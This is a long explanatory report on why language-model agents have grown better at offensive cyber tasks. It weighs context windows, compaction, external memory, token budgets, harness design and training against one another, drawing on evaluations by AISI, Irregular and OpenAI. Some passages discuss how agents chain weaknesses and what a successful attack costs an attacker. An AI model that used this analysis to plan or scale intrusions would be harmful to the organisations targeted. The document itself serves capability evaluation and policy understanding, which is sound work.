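# Context length, memory and the offensive cyber capabilities of language models

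## What context, memory and attack chains are

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. With access to tools, it can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose what to do next, and people now use models this way both to defend computer systems and to break into them. Over the past two years, models have become much better at breaking in. They have also become able to process more text at once, keep notes over long runs, and run faster and more cheaply. Some developers hold that these gains explain a good part of the growth in hacking ability, especially where an attack depends on connecting several weaknesses that do little harm on their own. Judging that claim requires care with terms, because "context", "memory" and "chain" each have several meanings in this field.

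### Models, windows and agents

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Osmani's *Context Window* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of a word. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account in one call, which is one request and its reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the window to a working memory and counts the reply as part of it. Early GPT models had windows of about 4,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages of text, based on the figure of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

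The model itself retains nothing between calls. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, every turn of a conversation sends the whole window again, so the model rereads a growing transcript with each new message. Anthropic calls what the model learned in training parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This memory stays the same throughout a run. A model may know from training what a common kind of software flaw looks like, but it can learn that a particular company left an old test account open only through the window.

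On its own, a model only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "agent" to mean a model plus everything around it that lets it act. When an agent repairs a program, for example, the model outputs a request to run the program's tests, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs them and returns the error message. The model then outputs a change to the code, and the process repeats until the tests pass or someone stops it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and resumes work.

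Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffolding" for the standing instructions and tool descriptions, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for explaining why an agent improved, since the instructions and the loop are both outside the model. Anthropic adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the model as a core component of an agent rather than the whole of it. An agent's score can therefore rise from one published test to the next without any improvement in the model.

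### Window, memory, budget and speed

Reports use "context" or "memory" to mean the model's context window, records that outlast the window, the total text the model processes in a run, or occasionally just fast and cheap processing. Each of these can change independently.

Suppose an agent calls a model 300 times, and the model reads 100,000 tokens on each call. The run uses 300 × 100,000 = 30 million tokens. A token budget is a limit on that total. The model never holds more than 100,000 tokens at once, and most of the 30 million are tokens it has already read on earlier calls. If each call after the first adds 2,000 new tokens and drops 2,000 old ones, the run contains 100,000 + 299 × 2,000 = 698,000 tokens of distinct text. By the last call, about six-sevenths of that text is no longer in the context window.

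Anything the agent still needs from the missing six-sevenths has to be preserved some other way. The harness can replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction, or the agent can write notes to a file and read them back later, which is called external memory. Neither makes the window larger. Both depend on a person or program choosing the right details to keep, and Anthropic cautions that a summary may omit some of them.

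A larger window would avoid the loss, but the model would have to read much more. If the same run kept everything, the last call would read 698,000 tokens and the average call 399,000, for a total of about 120 million, four times as much as before. The repeated reading takes less computation than this count suggests, because models can store intermediate results in what engineers call the KV cache. Accuracy and recall also fall as the number of tokens grows, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the model may not make good use of everything it keeps.

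Faster speeds and lower prices let an operator make more calls but don't change the capacity of each call. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the 30-million-token run costs $30. If the price falls by 90%, the same $30 buys ten runs, or one run ten times as long. Ten separate runs share no memory unless the harness carries notes between them, so lower token prices can raise the chance of at least one success without improving the agent's memory.

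In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes giving agents a budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt within a fixed context window. A compaction tool let the models keep track of more history in that window. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

Developers' wording can hide the difference. Anthropic's documentation uses "token budget" to mean the space remaining in a model's window. By that definition, the budget in the example above would be 100,000 tokens or fewer, not 30 million. OpenAI introduced its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "coherently working over millions of tokens in a single task", by which it meant work across a succession of windows joined by compaction, not one window of that size.

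### Vulnerabilities, exploit chains and attack paths

The entry for *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in systems, procedures, controls and implementation. This includes programming errors, but also a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds confident. An exploit is the means of using such a weakness. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describes a vulnerability as an existing flaw and an exploit as a tool that misuses it.

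An exploit chain is several software flaws that together achieve what none of them allows alone. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives an example of a chain with two flaws. Flaw A can do serious damage, but an attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine to exploit it. A stranger on the internet can exploit flaw B if a user of the machine takes some action, but its direct effects are slight. Exploiting B gives the stranger the access that A requires, so FIRST lets analysts describe the combination as having B's ease of access and A's damage.

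A flaw with a minor rating can therefore matter a great deal, even if the rating is correct. CVSS rates vulnerabilities one at a time, and FIRST offers guidance on chains but no formal measure for them. FIRST also asks analysts to score only the outcome they are confident an attacker can reach. If a flaw reveals an administrator's password to strangers, but nobody knows of a place where a stranger could use it, the analyst should record only the loss of a secret. If someone later finds such a place, the flaw becomes far more dangerous even though it hasn't changed.

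Human attackers chained flaws together long before language models did. In *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive to federal agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the word "chaining" and observed that some of the most damaging attacks had included flaws rated high, medium or even low. Attackers used the lesser flaws to get in and others to widen their access step by step. A newer directive (CISA, 2026) has replaced BOD 22-01, and federal agencies no longer have to use CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

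An attack path is broader than an exploit chain. It is a sequence of steps across machines and accounts that leads from a starting position to a target, and it may involve no software flaw. For example, an intruder with a receptionist's account might open a shared folder, find a password that a technician left there, and use the technician's account to reach the payroll server, all while every program works as intended. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends that defenders monitor plausible attack paths in this broader sense.

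Published tests of models use "chaining" for both, and for simpler things. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max requires the harder capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained puzzles with a hidden string as the solution, to involve "chaining two or more exploitation steps". It also describes cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, as exercises in chaining exploits, although the weaknesses in them include misconfigurations and valid but stolen accounts. Solving a two-step puzzle is weak evidence that a model can move through a company's network, and a model may get through a network without combining software flaws in a new way.

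### Why connecting weaknesses takes memory

An agent exploring a system finds the parts of an attack chain at different times. It might learn at tool call 20 that a folder is readable, and at call 280 that a service trusts whatever is in that folder. Neither finding looks important on its own. If the first is no longer in the context window or the agent's notes when the agent makes the second, it can't connect the two, however well it reasons.

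The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of findings. With *n* findings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 findings make 780 pairs. Order usually matters in a chain, as it did in FIRST's example, and counting both orders gives 1,560. There are 9,880 sets of three, ignoring order. Nearly all of these combinations are useless to an attacker, and no competent attacker would check them one by one. But it is hard to decide in advance which findings to discard, because each has 39 possible partners, most of which may still be undiscovered when the harness shortens the record.

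Small losses also add up. The 300-call run above produces about six windows' worth of text beyond the first, which might mean six rounds of summarising. If a detail that seems unimportant has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, independently of the other rounds, its chance of surviving all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. An agent that misreads a result early on will also build later steps on that error. Anthropic notes in its guide to evaluations that agents' mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns.

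Forty findings at 50 tokens each, however, take up only 2,000 tokens, which would have fitted into the window of an early GPT model. Windows fill up mainly with long command output, failed attempts and files that turned out to be irrelevant. A larger window lets an agent put off deciding which details to keep, but a model with better judgement could decide sooner and manage with less space. An agent may therefore miss a chain because it lacks memory or because it doesn't recognise the chain in the information it has, and a success rate alone does not show which happened.

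### The causal claim and its rivals

The strong claim is that models have become better at connecting separate weaknesses into a working attack largely because they can hold, keep and process more text. Some people in the security industry make a looser claim. GovInsider's *Why AI is making ‘low-severity’ vulnerabilities more dangerous* reports that Siddharth Deshpande of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued on a panel in August 2026 that agents can chain minor flaws and that more "resources and context" make them more effective. By "context", he could as easily have meant information about the target as the length of the context window.

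According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), most cyber challenges require a model to explore many paths, and the commands it runs can produce long logs that fill the context window. OpenAI therefore calls the model's improved handling of long tasks "one of the primary causes" of its better results in cybersecurity, an explanation it repeated in its launch announcement. OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows in these cybersecurity tests.

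The mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI's cyber results compare GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with earlier models that differ in much besides memory, and the card gives no cyber score for the new model confined to one context window. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of models, evaluated the new model without making full use of compaction and found it similar to the older GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and 1. This may support OpenAI's explanation, since the new model's advantage disappeared without full use of compaction. An equally possible explanation is that Irregular's challenges differed from OpenAI's in ways unrelated to memory. Apollo Research switched compaction on for the same model in tests of deception and sabotage and saw a slight overall improvement, though results got worse in some settings.

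Better reasoning is the most obvious rival explanation. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes models from eighteen months earlier as struggling with basic logic, writing limited code and lacking depth of reasoning. No amount of memory would have made up for those weaknesses. AISI also found large gains between generations of models on a simulated corporate network when each had the same 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 of 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A larger token budget cannot explain that difference, but longer context windows might, because models with the same budget can have windows of different lengths.

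Security-relevant training is harder to rule in or out. A model trained on more code and more vulnerability reports may immediately recognise a weakness that another model would have to work out from scratch. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on real software engineering tasks, including code review, which is similar to finding flaws. It also trained the model to work across several context windows, so even the gain in memory came partly from training.

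The harness can also improve performance while the model stays the same, by supplying better tools, clearer instructions or a sounder way of recovering from errors. AISI acknowledges in its work on 50-million-token runs that it cannot precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's, although models with the same type of harness differed in how well they used a large budget. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists improved compaction and "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" as features of one release, which makes it similarly hard to tell how much compaction contributed to those capabilities.

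Finally, the testers may have allowed more tokens. In one set of tests, AISI capped runs at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness, and it says both choices understate what models can do. Lifting such a cap would raise the scores of the same model with the same context window.

It is hard to say how much of an improvement each of these explanations accounts for, because each can depend on the others. AISI reports that older models had trouble keeping track of where they were and recovering from failures, so a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. In a hypothetical example, an old model might solve 10 tasks in 100, and 12 with better memory, while a new model solves 20 with the old memory and 40 with the better one. Better memory adds 2 tasks for the old model and 20 for the new one, and neither figure is memory's true share of the total 30-task improvement. An experiment can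 still measure the effect of memory on a given model by changing the memory while keeping the harness, tasks and budget fixed.

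## How models came to hold and process more text

Most of the growth in context windows happened within about a year. In early 2023, the model behind ChatGPT could take 4,096 tokens in one call. GPT-4 followed in March, with versions for 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, and by November Anthropic offered 200,000. In February 2024, Google announced a million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro. TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers* reported that Google presented it to developers at its I/O conference that May.

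The windows of the leading models in late 2026 are hardly any longer. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same limits for the previous model. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, the same size that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives for its predecessor. The Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, according to the website AI Toolbox. Users of Google's Gemini app without a paid plan get only 32,000.

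Context windows vary more among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models when it came out in January 2026, has a 256,000-token window. So does Google's much smaller Gemma 4 26B, according to TypingMind's *Gemma 4 26B*. Meta advertised 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, but that model was never among the most capable.

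OpenAI's context windows shrank for a while, from about a million tokens in GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to 400,000 in GPT-5 that August. GPT-5.2 still had 400,000 in December, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. OpenAI returned to a million in 2026 with GPT-5.4. It released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max during the period of smaller windows, and credited that model's better hacking results partly to improved handling of long tasks. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the improvement came from compaction and training, not from a longer window.

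Anthropic's recent results suggest the same thing. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos models are restricted-access counterparts of the Fable models, whose context window stayed at a million tokens from version 5.1 to 5.2. A longer window therefore probably explains none of the gain, though better use of the same window may explain some of it.

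### Why length is costly

Processing long text takes a lot of computing resources because of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. A model is a stack of layers, each with many attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head uses three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then mixes those tokens' values, giving most weight to the closest matches. If a log mentions "the same account", a head may link that phrase to an account name thousands of tokens earlier.

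Full attention compares every token with itself and with all earlier tokens, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per head for a text of *n* tokens. That is about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

At short lengths this hardly matters, because most of the computation goes into other operations, and the amount they need per token is constant. A model with 70 billion parameters, for example, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each new token, or 140 billion, before counting attention. If it has 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, each using lists of 128 numbers, attention adds 4 × 80 × 64 × 128, or about 2.6 million, operations for each earlier token. The two amounts are equal at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes 2.6 trillion operations for each new token,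 nearly 19 times as many as everything else.

Without some form of storage, the model would also have to repeat its work on the earlier text for every token it wrote. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new one arrives, so the system keeps them in the KV cache. The bytes needed for each token are:

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. "KV heads" means the number of separate sets of keys and values in each layer, which can be smaller than the number of attention heads. With 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per value, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A million tokens therefore need about 328 GB, although the text itself would take up only about 4 MB.

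The cache also takes time to read. A model can process many tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it normally writes its reply one token at a time, and with full attention the chips have to read the entire cache for each one. They also have to read the model's parameters, but one reading of those can serve many users at once, while users with different texts have different caches that must be read separately. The speed of a long-context reply therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

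### What made long windows affordable

In the example above, 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Older models had a separate set for each head. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 96 layers of 96 heads, also with a head size of 128. Its cache would take 4.7 MB per token at 2 bytes per value, or 4.7 TB for a million tokens. In 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google proposed that all heads in a layer share a single set. In 2023, Ainslie and colleagues, also at Google, found that using a small number of shared sets kept most of the speed advantage of a single set with little loss of quality.

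DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further and compressed the keys and values themselves. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 KB per token at 2 bytes per number. A million tokens would take about 70 GB, less than a quarter of the figure for the example model. DeepSeek offered a window of only 128,000 tokens at the time, so a small cache doesn't by itself produce a long window. Models tend to do badly at positions beyond those used in training, so developers have to adjust how a model represents position and train it further on long documents.

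Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens, usually without shrinking the cache. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component scores all the earlier tokens using little compute, and the main attention operation then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. This is risky for a long-running agent because the scoring component may leave out an old line that the agent needs. Other designs restrict most layers to recent text and let a few attend to the full context.

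Other methods save memory or time without changing the attention pattern. Storing each value in 1 byte instead of 2 halves the example cache to 164 GB but adds some rounding error. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes attention in small blocks so that the chip never writes the full table of comparisons to its main memory. The arithmetic is the same, but the chip spends much less time moving data.

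Hardware improved over the same period. The table below gives the memory and bandwidth of Nvidia's main data-centre chips. The last two columns apply those figures to the 328 GB cache.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold the cache | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 5 | 51 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 3 | 44 |
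| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2 | 49 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 2 | 134 |

The calculation is for one user and ignores the model's parameters, so a real system would need more chips. Memory grew faster than bandwidth from the H100 to the B300, so fewer chips could hold the cache, but that smaller group could not read it any faster. Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, has no more memory than the B300 but nearly three times the bandwidth.

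With a model built like GPT-3, the cache for a million tokens would fill 59 H100s. With the 80-layer example and 1-byte values, it would fill a little over half of one Rubin chip. Larger memory per chip accounts for a factor of 3.6 in this roughly hundredfold difference. The remaining factor of about 29 comes from the model's design and the way the system stores the cache. Fewer KV heads account for a factor of 12, lower precision for 2 and fewer layers for 1.2.

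This comparison probably overstates the contribution of design, because GPT-3 had a window of only 2,048 tokens and OpenAI had little reason to shrink its cache. The gain from lower precision also comes partly from hardware, since newer chips can calculate directly with lower-precision numbers. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for leading closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because their developers publish too little about their architecture. Still, memory per chip has grown far too little to explain a 250-fold increase in window length.

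### What tokens cost now

An agent sends nearly the same text again with every call. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache after one call and reuses it if the next call begins with the same text. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available*, developers on Amazon's cloud service mark the reusable part of a prompt, and Amazon charges 90% less for that part when a later call reuses it. The stored text remains available for at least 30 minutes.

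Discounts have since become larger. These are standard prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |

Anthropic had already cut the price of cached input to a quarter of its previous level with Claude Fable 5.1, and left its other prices unchanged. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it came out in 2023. Since then, the price of new input to OpenAI's best model has fallen by less than three-quarters, while the price of cached input, which had no discount in 2023, has fallen to a seventy-fifth of what it was.

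Very long prompts still cost extra. When the input to GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and raises the output price by half for the entire request, according to TrustList. Google had a similar rule in 2024, when it charged $0.35 per million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Flash prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and $0.70 for longer ones.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from October 2026, gives long-context prices for the general-purpose models but not for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model. OpenAI does not explain the omission. If it means that the model doesn't accept very long prompts, OpenAI evidently did not consider them essential for security work.

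The 300-call run described earlier keeps all its text and grows from 100,000 to 698,000 tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the run's 120 million input tokens would cost about $1,790 without caching. Caching would cut that to about $100, including the charge for storing new text. If the harness used compaction to hold the average call at 100,000 tokens, reading cached text would cost about $12, plus the cost of producing and storing the summaries. Compaction can therefore save money even when all the text would fit in the context window.

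A harness that dropped the oldest 2,000 tokens before every call would keep changing the beginning of the prompt, and could lose the caching discount on most of what followed. At the full input price, 30 million tokens cost $240. It is usually cheaper to let the text grow for a while and then compact a large part of it at once.

The number of tokens a task takes can matter as much as their price. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Input and output prices fell by only a fifth between the two models, so most of the saving must have come from cheaper cached input or using fewer tokens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models need fewer output tokens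 on demanding tasks. Needing fewer tokens is an improvement in the model rather than the chips, but the two can't be distinguished by dollar cost alone.

Speed depends partly on what the customer pays. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 3.4-second delay before the reply and a rate of 47 tokens per second on Vercel's service. At those rates, an agent that made 300 calls and wrote 500 tokens each time would spend about 17 minutes waiting for replies to begin and 53 minutes writing. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price. A 2.5-fold speedup would cut the 53 minutes to about 21, but it would not shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a program to finish or another computer to respond.

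### How a run outlasts its window

Compaction and external memory are gains in software and training, and need no new hardware.

In the system that OpenAI offers to developers, compaction starts when the agent's transcript, which grows with each command and result, passes a threshold such as 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's server then pauses the reply, has the model condense the earlier material into one item, removes the older text and lets the model continue. On later calls, the harness can leave out everything before this item. If the transcript reaches the threshold again, the server repeats the process, and the new summary has to cover both the old summary and the newer text.

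A developer can also start compaction manually, for example when an agent finishes one part of a task. If the developer gave the agent an extra tool in the middle of the run, automatic compaction preserves the tool's description, but manual compaction does not, so the harness has to supply it again. Otherwise, the agent could retain a finding but lose the tool it needs to follow it up.

More generally, a summary may leave out a detail that later matters. If the harness has discarded the original text, the agent can recover the detail only by repeating the work. In a real attack, that would take time and give defenders another chance to notice.

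Outsiders also cannot easily check what a summary contains. OpenAI encrypts the compacted item and says it is "not intended to be human-interpretable". If an agent fails to connect two weaknesses after compaction, a tester cannot read the item to find out whether the first weakness was still recorded there. This makes it harder to tell a loss of memory from a failure of reasoning, at least for testers who rely on OpenAI's own compaction.

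Developers now also train models to support compaction. *Experiment Report*, a test of OpenAI's compaction by the shopping app company Fetch Rewards, describes GPT-5.4 as the first mainline model trained to support it. Some months earlier, OpenAI had trained a specialised model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to work across several context windows. Training may improve what a model puts into its summaries or how well it resumes work from them, but neither improvement would change the advertised size of its context window.

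With external memory, the model outputs a request to save a note, and the harness writes the note to a file or database, where it takes up no space in the window. Later the model outputs a request to open the file or search the database, and the harness puts the result into the next call. Searching documents this way became common when windows were small, and Google Cloud's *Long context* attributes the rapid adoption of such techniques to that limit.

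A saved note keeps its exact wording however many times the harness compacts the transcript, which is useful for names, addresses and other details that a summary might not preserve exactly. But the model has to save the note and later find it. An agent that finds a weakness in a payroll program might search its notes for "payroll" and miss an entry about a shared folder that the program uses. Notes can also be wrong or out of date, and a model that reads a note hundreds of calls after it was written may treat it as established fact. Experiments on memory can measure how often such errors occur.

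Some harnesses also divide the work among several agents, each with its own context window. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A thousand windows of a million tokens each could hold a billion tokens, far more than any single model can read at once. But the lead agent normally works from the subagents' reports, so it can't connect weaknesses that different subagents found unless the reports mention them.

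## Experiments that give models more tokens

Because compaction lets a run continue past the context window and cached input is cheap, testers can let one model work much longer on the same tasks and measure how much its hacking results improve. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found that more tokens helped a great deal, and helped newer models most. But they varied the token budget, not the context window, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether models hack better because they can hold more text.

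### Budgets of 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported tests of models from November 2025 or earlier on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI ran models for up to 50 million tokens with compaction. Irregular took a similar approach but limited runs to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Both organisations found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers normally allowed.

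Older models also improved with a larger budget, but by less. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the size AISI used in a later paper. AISI considers its samples large enough to show that the budget matters but too small to give precise success rates.

Testers don't need a separate set of runs for each budget. They can let every attempt run to the limit and note how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. The success rate at a budget of *B* tokens is then:

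*S*(*B*) = attempts that succeeded within *B* tokens / all attempts

An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, considers this the most credible way to compare budgets, because the model, tasks and runs are the same at each one. However, an agent that knows it must finish within 2 million tokens may work differently from one with 50 million available, so this method could underestimate success rates at small budgets.

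AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. At that rate, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or a budget of about 660 million tokens. The pattern can't hold at every budget, since the same line would reach zero at about 1 million tokens, where a real model might still solve some easy tasks.

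A logarithmic curve appears whenever tasks differ widely in the number of tokens they need, with about as many needing 1 to 2 million as 10 to 20 million. Each doubling of the budget then brings a similar number of new tasks within reach, so the curve doesn't require anything special about how models work.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of AISI's data. It covers ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the paper sets a low threshold for improvement, which is a success rate rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By comparison, AISI's illustrative model gains about 18 points per tenfold increase.

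More tokens don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* compared attack with defence. Success on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with spending, but on BOTS v1, where agents investigate an intrusion, runs that cost more did not necessarily do better.

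AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, and can try something else if it didn't. AISI's harness also showed the models whether they had completed the task, but gave no hints about partial progress. An attacker would often, but not always, get similar feedback from the target.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on three measures: reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few output tokens it needs). On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on all three, and their reach and reliability improved most on harder tasks. The gain in efficiency is some evidence against the idea that models improved mainly by processing more text, since newer models solved tasks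 with less output than their predecessors. In later work, however, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### What a success costs

Irregular's runs were about as cheap as AISI's. They averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few approached $100.

The price of a run matters less to an attacker than the price of a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this as:

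expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The expected cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On a challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, which combined moving between machines with exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at an average of $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved, even though the low success rates look reassuring.

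The dollar figures are imprecise. At a 1.7% success rate, an attacker needs 59 attempts on average, but 59 attempts give only about a 64% chance of at least one success. The success rates are consistent with one success in 60 attempts and one in 24, although Irregular doesn't give the counts. If the second rate does come from one success in 24 attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 21%, which corresponds to a cost per success of $190 to $38,000.

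Successful attempts at the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because an agent stops when it succeeds, while most failed attempts run to the limit. The cost per success is therefore lowest at an intermediate budget. If the budget is too small, few attempts succeed, and if it is too large, the tester pays for hundreds of calls after a run has gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their results on difficult tasks. If every success on Irregular's second challenge came before the run had cost $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

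The token limit that minimizes tokens per success can be far lower than the one that maximizes the success rate. AISI's illustrative model would use about 40 million tokens per success with a 2-million-token limit, and up to 167 million with a 50-million-token limit. Short runs would work better for someone with many easy targets, but they may never succeed against a single difficult system.

Irregular limits its argument to attackers who can retry freely. On a closely monitored system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lead them to fix the weakness, so the chance of success on the first few attempts matters more than the cost.

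### One long run or many short ones

An operator can use a large token budget serially, in one long run, or in parallel, across several shorter ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, treats these as different ways that extra computation can raise a score. Separate runs share no memory, so if 25 short runs do as well as one long one, the agent gains nothing by building on what it found earlier.

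AISI's illustrative average success rates, 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, don't show whether one long run is better than 25 short attempts that use the same total number of tokens. If the model has an independent 5% chance of solving any task on each short attempt, 25 attempts give a 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72% chance of at least one success, well above the long run's 30%. But if the model always solves one task in twenty within 2 million tokens and never solves the others, 25 short attempts still solve only 5% of the tasks, and the long run solves six times as many.

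McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones on five benchmarks, none of them about security. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Models solved 65.7% of these tasks when they had 10 million tokens in one long run, and 72.0% when the researchers split the same total among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting only began to do better at a total somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, presumably because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, splitting began to help at about 219,000 tokens and eventually raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%.

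Newer models gained less from separate runs on all five benchmarks, and on TerminalBench Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run. This could be because newer models are better at keeping and using what they learn during a run, or because they are better at noticing and correcting mistakes and so benefit less from starting again. Repeating the comparison on cyber tasks would be more useful for judging the role of memory than increasing the total token budget again.

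### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve falls to a chosen level, which for AISI is 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

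According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

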